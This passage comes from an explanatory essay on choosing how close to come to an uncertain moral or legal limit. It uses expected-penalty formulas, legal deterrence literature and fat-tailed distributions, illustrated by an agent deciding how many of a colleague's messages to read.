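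The same reasoning can test a value of K that somebody has already chosen. A K of 100 suits a principal who would accept a 1 per cent chance of an invasion for any gain above 1, which is the gain from sorting one message. If K is really between 500 and 1,000, the expected wrongness of reading 80 messages is between 11 and 23 units, compared with 2.3 in the standard case.

This way of finding K comes from standard decision theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* explains that if a pattern of permissible choices meets certain conditions, those choices maximize the expected value of some set of numbers, called *utilities*. One of the conditions is *continuity*, roughly that a very slight change in the probabilities never makes an impermissible option permissible. These utilities need not be proportional to how good or bad the outcomes are.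 A principal who refuses the gain of 5 may think an invasion very bad or may dislike gambling with privacy, and the inferred K mixes the two.

### Answers that no single penalty fits

Suppose the same principal also accepts a gain of 20 at a 10 per cent chance of crossing. That implies a K of at most 200, but refusing a gain of 5 at a 1 per cent chance implied a K of at least 500. The principal may be treating 1 and 10 per cent as roughly the same small chance, or may be picturing a slight overshoot in one question and a large one in the other.

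The agent can show the principal that the two answers conflict. If the penalty K is 200, a 1 per cent chance of crossing carries an expected penalty of 2 units, so the principal should have accepted it for a gain of 5. If K is 500, a 10 per cent chance carries an expected penalty of 50 units, so the principal should have refused it for a gain of 20. The principal may then withdraw one of the answers. If not, the agent can try both values of K and see how much its choice changes.

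Some conflicts remain after reflection. Pruss (2022), in *another thought on consequentializing*, considers setting the penalty, K, so high that people always obey a moral constraint. If you may not violate the constraint even to save a million lives, K must be worth more than a million lives. Suppose you can save ten thousand people by an act that has a 1 per cent chance of falling under such a constraint. The expected penalty is more than ten thousand lives, so you must let them die, which Pruss finds very implausible.

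Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, describes the general difficulty. If some amount of good outweighs a small risk of violating a duty, it seems that a larger amount should outweigh a larger risk, and eventually a certainty. One solution is to cap the gains. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, saving lives can never be worth more than 100 in total, while killing an innocent person counts as 1,000 against. Certain killing is then never permissible, but a risk of up to 10 per cent can be. Pruss's two judgements are consistent in the same way if saving a million people is worth 100, saving ten thousand is worth 50, and K is 150. The drawback is that each additional life counts for less than the one before.

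The gain in the messages example has such a ceiling, because the whole job is worth at most 120 units. Any K above 120 therefore rules out an action that is certain to invade privacy, while a K of 500 still allows a risk of up to 24 per cent for the full 120-unit gain.

### The case for multiplying

In *Decision-Making under Moral Uncertainty*, Sepielli imagines a 1-in-1,000 chance that an asteroid will wipe out humanity, and a million-dollar device that would deflect it. Obviously we should build the device, even though we will almost certainly never need it. How bad an outcome would be matters as well as how likely it is, and Sepielli asks whether this is also true when we are uncertain about morality itself.

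The penalty can be hard to set because rival moral theories may have no common scale for the size of a wrong. Van de Poel (2025), in *Acceptable risk under moral uncertainty*, rejects averaging across theories partly for this reason and partly because nobody could give the people affected the moral reasons behind such a decision. The agent with the messages avoids the problem if it is unsure only where one rule's limit lies, because the same K then applies at every possible cutoff.

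Olsen (2018), in *Subjective Rightness and Minimizing Expected Objective Wrongness*, uses the multiplication to define right action. An act is *objectively* right if it is right given all the facts, and *subjectively* right if it is right given the agent's limited information. Olsen proposes that an act is subjectively right if and only if no alternative has a lower expected objective wrongness.

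In his dissertation, *Variations on Some Rossian Themes*, Olsen (2015) argues for an earlier version of this theory with a case from Frank Jackson. Dr Jill can treat a patient's minor skin complaint with any of three drugs. Drug A will certainly relieve it without curing it. One of B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, but she can't tell which. She should obviously prescribe A, although she knows it is not the objectively right choice. A rule that requires her to do what she believes is objectively right, or what is most likely to be objectively right, therefore fails. Olsen supposes that prescribing A is wrong to degree 10, and B and C each have an even chance of being wrong to degree 0 or 100. The expected wrongness is 10 for A and 50 for each of the others, so his rule selects A.

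A rule that maximizes some expected good can also select A, but Olsen objects that it ties subjective rightness to one theory of what makes acts right. A Kantian with good reason to accept Kant's theory would have to follow a standard from a different theory. Degrees of wrongness don't presuppose a particular theory, because the agent takes them from whichever theory the evidence supports.

Olsen's scale starts at 0 for an act that is not wrong and has no upper limit. Killing one person might score 100 and killing two people 200. He grants that assigning exact degrees would be very difficult in any realistic situation, and assumes only that it is possible in principle. The scale allows all three penalty shapes, since a barely wrong act could score 0.01 or 100. Olsen takes the probabilities from what the agent's evidence supports, so an overconfident agent's certainty that the cutoff is near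 100 does not change the expected wrongness of its act.

Olsen's rule leaves out gains, so an agent sorting the files merely as a favour would read none of the messages, since that has the lowest chance of being an invasion. The result changes if the agent has a duty to sort the files well. If each message it leaves unread adds 1 unit of wrongness, the total to minimize is (120 − x) + K × F(x), which is equivalent to maximizing x − K × F(x). Olsen's argument supports weighing sorting against privacy only to the extent that poor sorting is itself a wrong.

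### Tenenbaum's case against multiplying

Tenenbaum calls any view a *multiplicative model* if it makes the rightness of an act depend on probabilities multiplied by values. He thinks such a model suits *consequentialists*, who judge acts by how much good they produce, but not *deontologists* who think that morality forbids certain kinds of act as such. If lying is wrong because it expresses disrespect, a 30 per cent chance of lying need not express 30 per cent as much disrespect. It is unclear what the product of probability and value measures when there is no quantity to maximize.

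By his own account, risk changes which act a person performs. Killing, endangering and imposing a trivial risk are different acts under different rules. A person may endanger a life only for a very significant good, but may impose a trivial risk for a small one. Reading 40 messages would then be ordinary filing, while reading 95 would be gambling with a colleague's privacy, and each would need its own rule.

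Tenenbaum also thinks deontologists may accept that a very small difference in risk cannot on its own make an impermissible act permissible. Suppose it is impermissible to shoot an attacker because a bystander is running towards the line of fire. Aiming a millimetre further from the bystander lowers the risk slightly, but it seems absurd that this could make the shot permissible. Yet continuity implies that somewhere along the scale of risk, a difference that small does make an impermissible act permissible.

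His last argument concerns repetition. A man sometimes brings his dog to work, where a colleague has an allergy that would be dangerous only if they got stuck in a lift with the dog. The risk is tiny, and he is permitted to take it. Then he becomes the lift operator and brings the dog every day. Each trip is as safe as before, but he is not permitted to make a policy of it. It is hard to explain why with a formula that scores each trip separately and adds up the results.

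Another reason for doubt, described in the encyclopedia entry, is that expected utility theory requires that an outcome's value not depend on how likely it was. If the cutoff is 97 and the agent reads 95 messages, it incurs no penalty, yet the colleague could reasonably object to the risk it took. A deontologist may think that recklessness wrongs people even when it doesn't harm them.

### Replies to Tenenbaum

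Tenenbaum's argument about small differences is weakest against anyone who already accepts a sharp cutoff. His principle that a tiny change in risk never matters is a sorites premise, as he acknowledges, and it needs some device to stop it from permitting every risk. Epistemicists hold that one message can separate permitted reading from an invasion, so they can hardly object to a theory on which a tiny change in risk sometimes matters. He writes in a footnote that epistemicism would require him to reword his claim about vague categories of risk but would change nothing fundamental. That may be true of his claim that the categories differ in kind, but it doesn't defend the principle against this objection.

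Tenenbaum also has trouble explaining cases where the stakes rise but the probability stays the same. In his example, a man charges children $20 to pet his llama, which he knows does not spit. He then learns that llama saliva would leave one girl in agony for life, so he should no longer let her near it. If K multiplies the probability, the rise in K explains this easily. Tenenbaum has to suggest that after learning of the allergy, the man may no longer know that the llama doesn't spit, although the allergy has no bearing on whether it does.

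Repeating a job affects the risk of crossing differently when the limit is the same each time. If an agent does 100 jobs with independent 1 per cent risks, the chance of at least one crossing is 63 per cent. If it reads the same number of messages from the same colleague in all 100 jobs, and the cutoff never moves, the chance stays at 1 per cent, but a crossing would mean 100 invasions. The formula gives an expected wrongness of K in both cases. A principal who cares about the difference can make the penalty depend on the number of crossings, although Tenenbaum doubts that assigning a value to a pattern of acts could capture something as vague as "not too often".

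The most general reply is that the numbers need not explain why a choice is permissible. On one orthodox reading, expected utility theory describes a pattern in the permissible choices, and K is a convenient way to record that pattern. Tenenbaum accepts that some formula might match the verdicts of the best deontological theory, and argues only that the formula would not make them correct. An agent that has to stop somewhere can use such a formula without knowing what makes the verdicts correct. But if K only records the principal's choices, it is a weak guide to gambles very unlike the ones the principal considered.

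### What an infinite penalty means

Some principals will say that no amount of sorting could justify any chance of an invasion. This makes K infinite, so any positive probability of crossing carries an infinite expected penalty, which outweighs every finite gain. In the standard case, the chance of crossing at 40 messages is about one in a billion. An infinite K rules out even that, which might leave the agent unable to read anything.

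Taken literally, an infinite penalty also makes all risks of crossing equally bad, because a 1 per cent chance and a 99 per cent chance both have an infinite expected penalty. A *lexicographic* ordering avoids this by ranking options first by their probability of crossing and using the gain only to break ties. An agent that follows it will always prefer 39 messages to 40, whatever the 40th is worth. Both versions violate continuity, since any chance of crossing, however small, rules out an option that would be best if the chance were zero.

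A principal who accepts any positive probability of crossing in return for a finite gain has a finite K. The principal who took a gain of 10 at a 1 per cent chance of crossing has a K of at most 1,000, even if that principal also calls privacy priceless. Refusals only raise the lower bound on K, so no number of them can show that it is infinite.

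## Calculating how far to stay back

When the penalty is finite, the agent can weigh each further message against the risk that it brings. Let B(x) be the total gain from reading x messages, which in the standard case is simply x. With a fixed penalty and no forfeiture, the expected net value is:

N(x) = B(x) − K × F(x)

### When to stop reading

One more message adds the gain rate b. It also adds K times the credence that this message is the one that crosses the cutoff, which is roughly K × f(x). As long as the gain is larger, the agent should go on. It stops where the two are equal:

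b = K × f(x)

In the standard case, b is 1 and K is 100, so the agent stops when its credence that the next message will be the one that crosses the cutoff reaches 1 in 100. Its credence that it has already crossed the cutoff is F(x), which is usually larger.

For a bell curve with spread s, let d be the distance that the agent keeps from the centre. The density at that distance is exp(−d²/(2s²)) / (s√(2π)). Setting this equal to b/K and solving for d gives:

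d = s × √(2 × ln(K / (b × s × √(2π))))

With the standard values, the fraction inside the logarithm is 3.99, its logarithm is 1.38, and d is 10 × √2.77, or 16.6. The agent would stop at 83.4 messages, with a 4.8 per cent chance of having crossed the cutoff. It can only read whole messages, so it stops at 83.

### Why the equation has two solutions

The density rises to a peak of about 0.04 at 100 messages and then falls, so it equals 0.01 twice, the second time at 116.6 messages.

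| Position | Gain from the next message | Expected penalty from the next message | Expected net value so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 1 | 0.04 | 69.9 |
| 80 | 1 | 0.54 | 77.7 |
| 83.4 | 1 | 1.00 | 78.6 |
| 90 | 1 | 2.42 | 74.1 |
| 100 | 1 | 3.99 | 50.0 |
| 110 | 1 | 2.42 | 25.9 |
| 116.6 | 1 | 1.00 | 21.4 |
| 120 | 1 | 0.54 | 22.3 |

The equation finds every point where the net value is momentarily level, which may be a peak or a trough. At a peak, the *second-order condition* also holds:

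B″(x) − K × f′(x) < 0

Here f′ is the slope of the density and B″ is the rate at which the gain rate changes. When every message is worth the same, B″ is zero, and the condition requires the density to be still rising. The density is rising at 83.4 and falling at 116.6, so the lower solution is a maximum and the upper one is a minimum, the worst stopping place above 83.4. By 116.6 messages the agent has almost certainly crossed the cutoff, so reading on adds little to the penalty it already expects. If later messages are worth less, B″ is negative and the condition is easier to meet.

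### Checking the ends of the range

The lower solution is better than nearby stopping points, but it may still be worse than one end of the range. In the standard case it is much better than reading all 120 messages, which is worth only 22.3. With a penalty of 30, the equation gives a stopping point of 94 messages and a net value of 85.8, while reading all 120 is worth 90.7. Reading all 120 is better than the equation's solution for penalties between about 25 and 37. Below 25, the density never reaches b/K, so the equation has no solution and the agent should read everything. Comparing the solution with the ends of the range matters even more where gains continue far beyond the cutoff.

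The agent also has to check whether it should stop at zero. With a spread of 30 and a penalty of 20,000, the formula gives a stopping point of −0.25 messages, so the expected penalty for even the first message exceeds its value. Raskolnikov (2017), in *Probabilistic Compliance*, gives a legal example. A company can sell a business tax-free only if it transfers "substantially all" of its assets, and nobody knows exactly what share that is. He plots the expected gain for two companies, one of which finds transferring assets more costly. That company's curve peaks inside the range, but the gain there is negative, so it should abandon the deal.

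### Raising the penalty

| Penalty K | Stops at | Distance kept | Chance of crossing | Expected wrongness | Expected net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 83.4 | 16.6 | 4.8% | 4.8 | 78.6 |
| 1,000 | 72.8 | 27.2 | 0.33% | 3.3 | 69.5 |
| 10,000 | 65.4 | 34.6 | 0.027% | 2.7 | 62.7 |

A penalty a hundred times as large only about doubles the distance. The formula uses the logarithm of the penalty, so each tenfold increase in the penalty adds about 460 to the square of the distance. The distance grows this slowly because the bell curve's density falls very quickly away from the centre, and it would grow differently under a credence with fatter tails. The expected wrongness even falls as the penalty rises, because the agent stays so much further back that the lower probability of crossing outweighs the larger penalty.

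Since only the ratio K/b matters, halving the gain rate has the same effect on the distance as doubling the penalty.

Underestimating the penalty K does more harm than overestimating it. If K is really 100 and the agent uses 1,000, it stops at 72.8 and gives up about 6 units of expected net value. If K is really 1,000 and the agent uses 100, it stops at 83.4, where the expected wrongness is 48 units, and gives up about 34 units of expected net value. An agent that can't decide between the two values therefore has a reason to lean towards the larger one.

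### Why doubt first holds the agent back and then releases it

With K at 100, an agent that is less sure where the cutoff lies should stay further away from it, but only up to a point.

| Spread | Distance kept | Chance of crossing | Expected net value | Net value of reading all 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10.2 | 2.1% | 87.7 | 20.0 |
| 10 | 16.6 | 4.8% | 78.6 | 22.3 |
| 20 | 23.5 | 12.0% | 64.5 | 35.9 |
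| 24.2 | 24.2 | 15.9% | 59.9 | 40.4 |
| 30 | 22.7 | 22.5% | 54.8 | 45.2 |
| 40 | none, reads all 120 | 69.1% | 50.9 | 50.9 |

Widening the spread moves credence outwards from the centre, which at first raises the density at places the agent used to consider safe. With a spread of 10, the 76th message adds 0.22 units to the expected wrongness. With a spread of 20 it adds 0.97, nearly as much as the message is worth. But the agent's credence must total 100 per cent, so widening the spread further eventually lowers the density there too. With a spread of 40, the same message adds only 0.83 units, and even the message at the centre adds slightly less than 1.

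The distance is greatest when the spread is 0.242 × K/b, where the two are equal. At larger spreads, the two solutions of the equation move towards each other, and they meet at the centre when the spread is 39.9. Above that, every message brings in more gain than it adds in expected penalty. Reading everything becomes the better choice at a slightly smaller spread. With a spread of 39, the equation still gives a stopping point of 91.7, where the net value is 50.1, but reading all 120 messages is worth 50.4.

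An agent in this position reads all 120 messages because the gain of 120 units exceeds the expected wrongness of 69. It resembles Edgington's dieter, who keeps eating because no single chocolate makes a difference, but the agent has added up the total. Someone who finds its conclusion unacceptable has reason to reconsider the penalty, since 100 may be too low, or the penalty may need to vary instead of being fixed.

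With a growing penalty of k per message of overshoot, the release never happens. One more message then costs k whenever the agent has already crossed, so the stopping condition is:

b = k × F(x)

Because F only rises, this equation has one solution, and it is always a maximum. If k is 5, the agent stops where its chance of having crossed is 1 in 5, which is at 91.6 messages in the standard case. For this k, the distance is always 0.84 times the spread, so it keeps growing as doubt increases. With the mixed penalty of 50 plus 2.5 per message, the agent stops at 86.3 messages, between the stopping points for the fixed and the growing penalties.

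### Uncertain legal standards

Firms face a similar decision when a law requires "reasonable" care and no court has yet ruled on what that means for them. Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, a working paper of the US Federal Trade Commission, use the example of a railroad whose sparks may set fire to neighbouring fields. The railroad chooses a level of risk, x. It gains B(x) by running more trains or spending less on spark arresters, and its neighbours lose L(x) on average. The best level for the railroad and its neighbours combined is x*, where one more unit of risk adds as much to the railroad's gain as to the neighbours' average loss, so B′(x*) = L′(x*). A court will make the railroad pay if x exceeds the legal standard, but the railroad must choose x knowing only the distribution of standards the court might apply.

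If the payment is a constant fine K, the railroad's expected benefit is B(x) − K × F(x), the same formula as for the messages. At x* its slope is L′(x*) − K × F′(x*). Setting that to zero gives the fine that should lead the railroad to choose x*:

K* = L′(x*) / F′(x*)

The traditional advice was to divide the total harm by the probability of punishment. Calfee and Craswell instead divide the harm from one more unit of risk by the resulting increase in the probability of punishment. They note that the two methods agree only when the offender has only two options, such as committing a murder or not.

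Suppose, for example, that reading x messages does the colleague a total of x²/180 units of harm. The next message then does x/90 units of harm. Each message is worth 1, so the best number to read is 90. At 90, the total harm is 45 units and the chance of crossing is 15.87 per cent, so the traditional fine is 45/0.1587, or 284. An agent facing that fine would stop at 78. The formula gives a fine of 1/0.0242, or 41.3, which makes the agent stop at 90.

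In law, a fine is a tool for influencing what firms do, and lawmakers can set it too high or too low. The agent's K instead measures how bad crossing the cutoff is. If K is right, holding back 16.6 messages in the standard case is not excessive caution, because no other position has a higher expected net value.

### Fines that jump and fines that start at zero

Courts usually base payments on the harm done. Under *full damages*, a railroad that exceeds the standard pays for all the harm, L(x), so the payment jumps from zero to a large sum at the standard. The expected benefit is B(x) − F(x) × L(x), and its slope at x* is:

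[1 − F(x*)] × L′(x*) − F′(x*) × L(x*)

The two terms have opposite effects, and either can be larger. The railroad may get away without paying, so it ignores part of the extra harm it causes, which encourages it to go past x*. Calfee and Craswell call this *undercompliance*. But holding back a little also lowers its chance of paying the whole sum, which encourages *overcompliance*, or stopping short of x*.

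Under *incremental damages*, the railroad pays only for the harm above what the standard would have allowed. The payment starts at zero, so a railroad that has barely exceeded the standard would gain almost nothing by moving back within it. The second term is therefore zero, which leaves [1 − F(x*)] × L′(x*). This is never negative, so the railroad can err only by going too far.

The table applies both rules to the messages, with the same harm as before and a best level of 90.

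| What the agent pays for if it crosses | Stops at, with spread 10 | Stops at, with spread 30 |
|---|---|---|
| the harm from all the messages it has read | 88.4 | 91.8 |
| only the harm from messages past the cutoff | 109.3 | 120 |

Penalizing everything makes the agent slightly too cautious when the spread is 10 and slightly too bold when it is 30. Penalizing only the excess makes it too bold in both cases.

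Schwartz's encyclopedia entry *Legal Error* (1998) explains the incremental rule with Marcel Kahan's example of a fence that protects passers-by from cricket balls. The best height is ten feet, but every court wrongly demands eleven. If the owner of a ten-foot fence has to pay only for injuries that an eleven-foot fence would have prevented, paying costs less than adding the extra foot, so the courts' error doesn't make the owner overbuild. Schwartz thinks the rule makes sense in principle but is hard to apply to something like speeding, where nobody can tell which victims a slower driver would have missed. Courts may then charge the driver for all the harm.

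Equal chances of error in each direction do not cancel out either. Calfee and Craswell consider full damages for accidents that each cost the same amount. The probability of an accident is x, and the standard has a symmetric, single-peaked distribution centred on x*, with cumulative distribution function F. The agent overcomplies if x* × F′(x*) is greater than 1 − F(x*), which is one half. The product is the area of a rectangle x* wide and as high as the peak of the density. The rectangle encloses the left half of the distribution, so its area is more than one half, unless x* is so close to zero that the rectangle is too narrow.

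Schwartz concludes that overcompliance generally dominates under full damages unless courts' views vary widely. He also warns that the lack of evidence about how often courts err and how people respond greatly limits the practical use of the analysis.

### Simulations and experiments

*Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (Craswell and Calfee, 1986), the journal article that followed the working paper, reports simulations of the effect of uncertainty. Raskolnikov replicated one simulation, in which the best level and the centre of the distribution are both 500, and added the probability that the chosen position is lawful.

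| Spread | Chosen position | Probability that it is lawful |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 497 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 476 | 0.99 |
| 50 | 425 | 0.93 |
| 100 | 407 | 0.82 |
| 200 | 429 | 0.64 |
| 300 | 466 | 0.55 |
| 400 | 500 | 0.50 |
| 500 | 529 | 0.48 |
| 1,000 | 626 | 0.45 |

The pattern is the same as for the messages. As doubt grows, the actor first moves back and then forward again, and the greatest distance in the table, 93, is close to the spread that produces it. The actor ends up at or very near the best level with a spread of either 1 or 400, but it is almost certainly within the law at 1 and has an even chance of breaking the law at 400.

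Raskolnikov argues that the probability of being lawful is a better measure of caution than the position, because it falls steadily as uncertainty grows. He finds this relationship in all 40 symmetric scenarios he examined, although in nine of them it reverses when uncertainty is very high. He dismisses those reversals as unrealistic because even the most careful behaviour in them would carry a significant risk of being illegal. That reason doesn't apply to an agent with a spread of 40 messages, which knows that reading one or two is safe.

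*Behavior Under Vague Standards* (Hoeppner and Lyhs, 2016) tested the theory in a laboratory by varying how uncertain a threshold was, and found a U-shaped response. Participants moved a slider and could see the payoff for each position, as numbers and on a graph. The experiment therefore shows how people choose when the calculation has been done for them, and is weaker evidence about people who have to estimate the probabilities themselves.

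### Whether uncertainty makes the agent worse off

Moving the stopping point reduces the agent's loss from uncertainty but does not eliminate it. Baker and Raskolnikov, in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, show that if sanctions grow in proportion to the size of the violation, more uncertainty about the standard always leaves a firm worse off, as long as the average standard stays the same. In the messages example, spreading out the credence without moving its mean either increases the expected overshoot or leaves it unchanged, wherever the agent stops. If the penalty grows by 5 with each message past the cutoff, the best achievable net value is 100 − 1.4 × s, where s is the spread. That is 86 for a spread of 10 and 58 for a spread of 30.

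With a fixed penalty, a wider spread can either lower or raise the net value. It raises F(x) below the centre and lowers it above the centre, so an agent that stops short of the centre does worse, as the table of spreads shows. But once the spread is wide enough for the agent to read all 120 messages, widening it further helps. The net value rises from 50.9 with a spread of 40 to 54.5 with a spread of 50, because the agent thinks the cutoff is more likely to be beyond 120.

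Baker and Raskolnikov connect their result to a survey by the accounting firm Grant Thornton, in which three quarters of 2,580 businesses said they would accept higher taxes in return for clearer guidance on acceptable tax planning. The result could explain these answers, but so could a simple dislike of risk.

They also find that uncertainty about the size of the penalty makes no difference to a firm that cares only about averages. An agent that thinks K is equally likely to be 500 or 1,000 can therefore use 750 and stop at 73.9 messages. This works only if the size of the penalty is unrelated to where the cutoff lies.

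When gains differ between agents, uncertainty can also be useful because it lets those with more to gain go further. Under a known standard, people with very different costs all choose exactly the required level (Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci, 2024, *Differentiation through Legal Uncertainty*). If everyone knew that the cutoff was 100, agents that gained 0.5, 1 or 2 units per message would all read 100. With the standard credence, they read 79.6, 83.4 and 88.2. According to the abstract of the paper's published version, uncertainty improves incentives for people whose costs are unusually high or low and worsens them for those in the middle.

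### If crossing forfeits the gain

Rearranged, the expected net value with forfeiture is:

N(x) = B(x) × [1 − F(x)] − K × F(x)

One more message is now worth B′(x) only if the agent has not crossed. If that message is the one that crosses, the agent loses B(x) as well as incurring K. Setting the slope to zero gives B′(x) × [1 − F(x)] = [B(x) + K] × f(x), or:

f(x) / [1 − F(x)] = B′(x) / [B(x) + K]

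The left side is the *hazard rate*, the credence per message that the cutoff comes next, given that the agent has not passed it yet. The right side is the gain from one more message divided by everything the agent stands to lose.

In the standard case the two sides are equal at 80.0 messages, so forfeiture makes the agent stop about 3 messages earlier. The chance of crossing falls from 4.8 to 2.3 per cent. When K is zero, the agent still stops at 84.1 messages, almost where it would stop if it kept its gain and faced a penalty of 100.

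A bell curve's hazard rate rises all the way along the scale, while the right side of the equation falls as the accumulated gain grows. The two sides therefore meet only once, at a maximum. Past that point the net value keeps falling, so reading everything is not better. Uncertainty about the cutoff also makes the agent stay further back than it would if it kept its gain. For spreads of 10, 20 and 30, the distance is 20.0, 31.8 and 39.3, compared with 16.6, 23.5 and 22.7 when the agent keeps its gain.

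These results depend on the forfeited gain growing with the agent's position. In Raskolnikov's model, a company that fails the test loses only a fixed benefit, such as a $100 million gain that depends on the sale being tax-free. This changes the calculation in the same way as a fixed penalty of that amount, so the stopping condition is again b = K × f(x). It has two solutions, and the ends of the range still need checking.

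## How the tails and very high stakes change the distance

The distance the agent keeps from the cutoff grows slowly with the penalty only if its credence about the cutoff's location falls as fast as a bell curve far from the centre, where the agent has the least evidence. Other curves give almost the same distance as a bell curve when the penalty is 100, but a very different distance when it is 10,000.

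### Four credences compared

The comparison uses four curves centred on 100 messages. A *Laplace* distribution has a sharp peak and falls by the same proportion with each message further from the centre. A *Cauchy* distribution looks like a bell curve near the centre, but far out its density falls only with the square of the distance. Its tails are too fat for it to have a standard deviation, so the scale g, the distance from the centre to either quartile, measures its width. A *uniform* distribution spreads credence evenly over a range and gives none outside it.

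As before, the agent sets the density equal to b/K and solves for the distance d.

| Credence | Density at distance d below the centre | Distance kept |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, spread s | exp(−d²/(2s²)) / (s√(2π)) | s × √(2 × ln(K / (b × s × √(2π)))) |
| Laplace, spread s | exp(−√2 × d/s) / (√2 × s) | (s/√2) × ln(K / (√2 × b × s)) |
| Cauchy, scale g | 1 / (π × g × (1 + d²/g²)) | g × √(K / (π × b × g) − 1) |
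| Uniform, spread s | 1 / (2√3 × s) as far as √3 × s, then 0 | √3 × s |

In the uniform case, each message inside the range adds the same expected penalty, so there is no equation to solve for the stopping point. With a spread of 10, the agent does best to stop at the lower end of the range if the penalty is above about 37, and to read everything if it is smaller.

With a gain rate of 1 and a spread or scale of 10, the distances are:

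| Credence | K = 100 | K = 10,000 | K = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 16.6 | 34.6 | 46.0 |
| Laplace | 13.8 | 46.4 | 79.0 |
| Cauchy | 14.8 | 178 | 1,784 |
| Uniform | 17.3 | 17.3 | 17.3 |

When the penalty is 100, the four answers are within 4 messages of each other. When it is 10,000, the uniform agent still reads 82 messages, the normal agent reads 65 and the Laplace agent 53. The Cauchy agent reads none, because a distance of 178 would put its stopping point below zero.

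If the penalty is a hundred times as large, the agent retreats to where the density is a hundredth of what it was. On the Laplace curve this always adds 32.6 messages to the distance, so the distance grows with the logarithm of the penalty. On the normal curve the density falls faster the further out the agent goes, so the distance grows only with the square root of the logarithm. On the Cauchy curve the agent goes about ten times as far, so the distance grows with the square root of the penalty.

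The Cauchy agent stops reading altogether once the penalty passes about 3,200. The Laplace agent stops at about 20 million, and the normal agent at about 10²³.

### Why fat tails can make the agent bolder

When the penalty is 100, the Cauchy agent stays slightly closer to the centre than the normal agent. It puts more credence in the far tail and so has less at moderate distances, which matter most when the penalty is modest.

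Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, shows the same trade-off with two distributions for global warming by the end of the century. Both give about a 10 per cent chance of warming of 4.5°C or more. Compared with the thin-tailed distribution, the fat-tailed one gives a higher chance of 20°C or more (1.7 per cent against 0.0045 per cent) but a lower chance of 2°C or more (23 per cent against 36 per cent).

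A small doubt about the spread, one source of fat tails, likewise matters only at high stakes. Suppose the agent assigns a 90 per cent probability to a spread of 10 and a 10 per cent probability to a spread of 30. With a penalty of 100, it stops at 83.3 messages, compared with 83.4 if it were certain the spread was 10. With a penalty of 10,000, it stops at 32 instead of 65.

### The limiting case of an infinite penalty

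As the penalty grows without limit, the normal, Laplace and Cauchy agents eventually read nothing, because each has some credence that even the first message crosses the cutoff. The uniform agent has no credence in any cutoff below 82.7, so it can read 82 messages even under an infinite penalty, only one fewer than the normal agent reads when the penalty is 100.

An infinite penalty therefore makes the agent's behaviour depend only on where its credence reaches zero, so the centre of the curve doesn't matter. If the agent is certain only that reading one or two messages is permitted, it reads two.

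Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, makes a similar objection to treating the loss of all consumption as infinitely bad. A society that did so would pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however small the chance of impact, even 1 in 10^1,000,000. Nordhaus thinks it more realistic to treat such a loss as extremely but not infinitely bad, because societies do tolerate tiny risks of ruin when prevention is enormously expensive.

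### Cutting off the tail

The Cauchy agent seems to be making a mistake by reading no messages, since it was supposed to know that reading 40 is permitted. It could set its credence in any cutoff below 40 to zero and scale up the rest to compensate. With a penalty of 10,000, it would then read 40 messages instead of none.

But the agent now stops exactly where it cut the tail. It would stop at 20 if it had cut there, and at 60 if it had cut there. With a penalty of 100, all three cuts produce a stopping point between 84 and 85. The choice of cut therefore determines the stopping point at high stakes but barely affects it at low stakes.

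A higher penalty also requires a clearer case. Reading 40 messages is better than reading none only if the expected wrongness is below 40, so the credence in a cutoff below 40 has to be less than 40/K, where K is the penalty. That limit is 40 per cent for a penalty of 100, 0.4 per cent for 10,000, and 1 in 25,000 for 1,000,000. Few people can tell from a feeling of obviousness whether they are 99.9 or 99.999 per cent sure. An agent may know, in the ordinary sense, that 40 messages are permitted and still not be sure enough to risk a penalty of a million.

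Clear cases are still evidence, and an agent that ignores them is using the wrong credence. The Cauchy curve gives 5.3 per cent to cutoffs below 40 messages, including 3.2 per cent to impossible cutoffs below zero. If the agent would refuse a bet at 19 to 1 that 40 messages is too many, the curve overstates the agent's credence in low cutoffs, and the agent should thin the tail. It should cut the tail off completely only where it would bet at any odds that the number of messages is not too many, which it might do at 2 messages but probably not at 40.

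An agent can lose far more by wrongly cutting the tail than by wrongly keeping it. Wrongly keeping it loses at most the value of the whole job, which is 120 units. But if a sound credence would give a 1 per cent chance that the cutoff is below 40, and the penalty is 10,000, then reading 40 messages gains 40 units and has an expected wrongness of 100.

In the example, either error would harm the colleague, who owns the messages and wants the files sorted, so the agent can ask the colleague where to make the cut. By contrast, if a railroad whose sparks threaten its neighbours' fields dismisses the tail, it keeps the savings while the neighbours bear the fires. It therefore has a motive to find the tail implausible, and the neighbours have a good claim to a say in where it makes the cut.

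### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The best-known argument about fat tails and high stakes comes from the economics of climate change. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argues that unlikely catastrophes can almost entirely determine the result of an expected-value calculation.

His model concerns future *consumption*, C, which is everything people get to enjoy after climate damage is subtracted. The less people have, the more an extra unit is worth to them. In the standard formula, an extra unit is worth C^(−η), where η measures aversion to risk. If η is 2, an extra unit is worth 4 times as much to people whose consumption has halved, and 10,000 times as much to people who have lost 99 per cent of it.

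1. In the simplest version, the logarithm of future consumption follows a bell curve with an unknown spread.
2. People estimate the spread from a limited number of observations. Averaging over the spreads that remain possible turns the bell curve into a *Student-t* distribution, whose tails fall only as a power of the distance.
3. Further into the bad tail, the value of an extra unit rises exponentially. It therefore grows faster than the probability shrinks, and the expected value of an extra unit is infinite.

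Taken literally, this means that people today should give up almost everything to secure a little more consumption in the future. Weitzman doesn't recommend that. He sets a minimum level of consumption, which depends on how much a society would pay to reduce the risk of its destruction. The *dismal theorem* is that the expected value of an extra unit of future consumption grows without limit as the amount society would pay grows. In one of his examples, civilization is worth 1,000 times annual consumption per person and has a 0.5 per cent chance of ending. With η at 2, people should be willing to give up about 83 per cent of their consumption to remove the risk.

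The theorem rests on three main assumptions:

- The spread is unknown, and the starting credence about it falls off slowly enough to leave very large spreads possible.
- Each further loss of consumption makes an extra unit more valuable, with no upper limit.
- Nobody has prior knowledge that limits the total damage.

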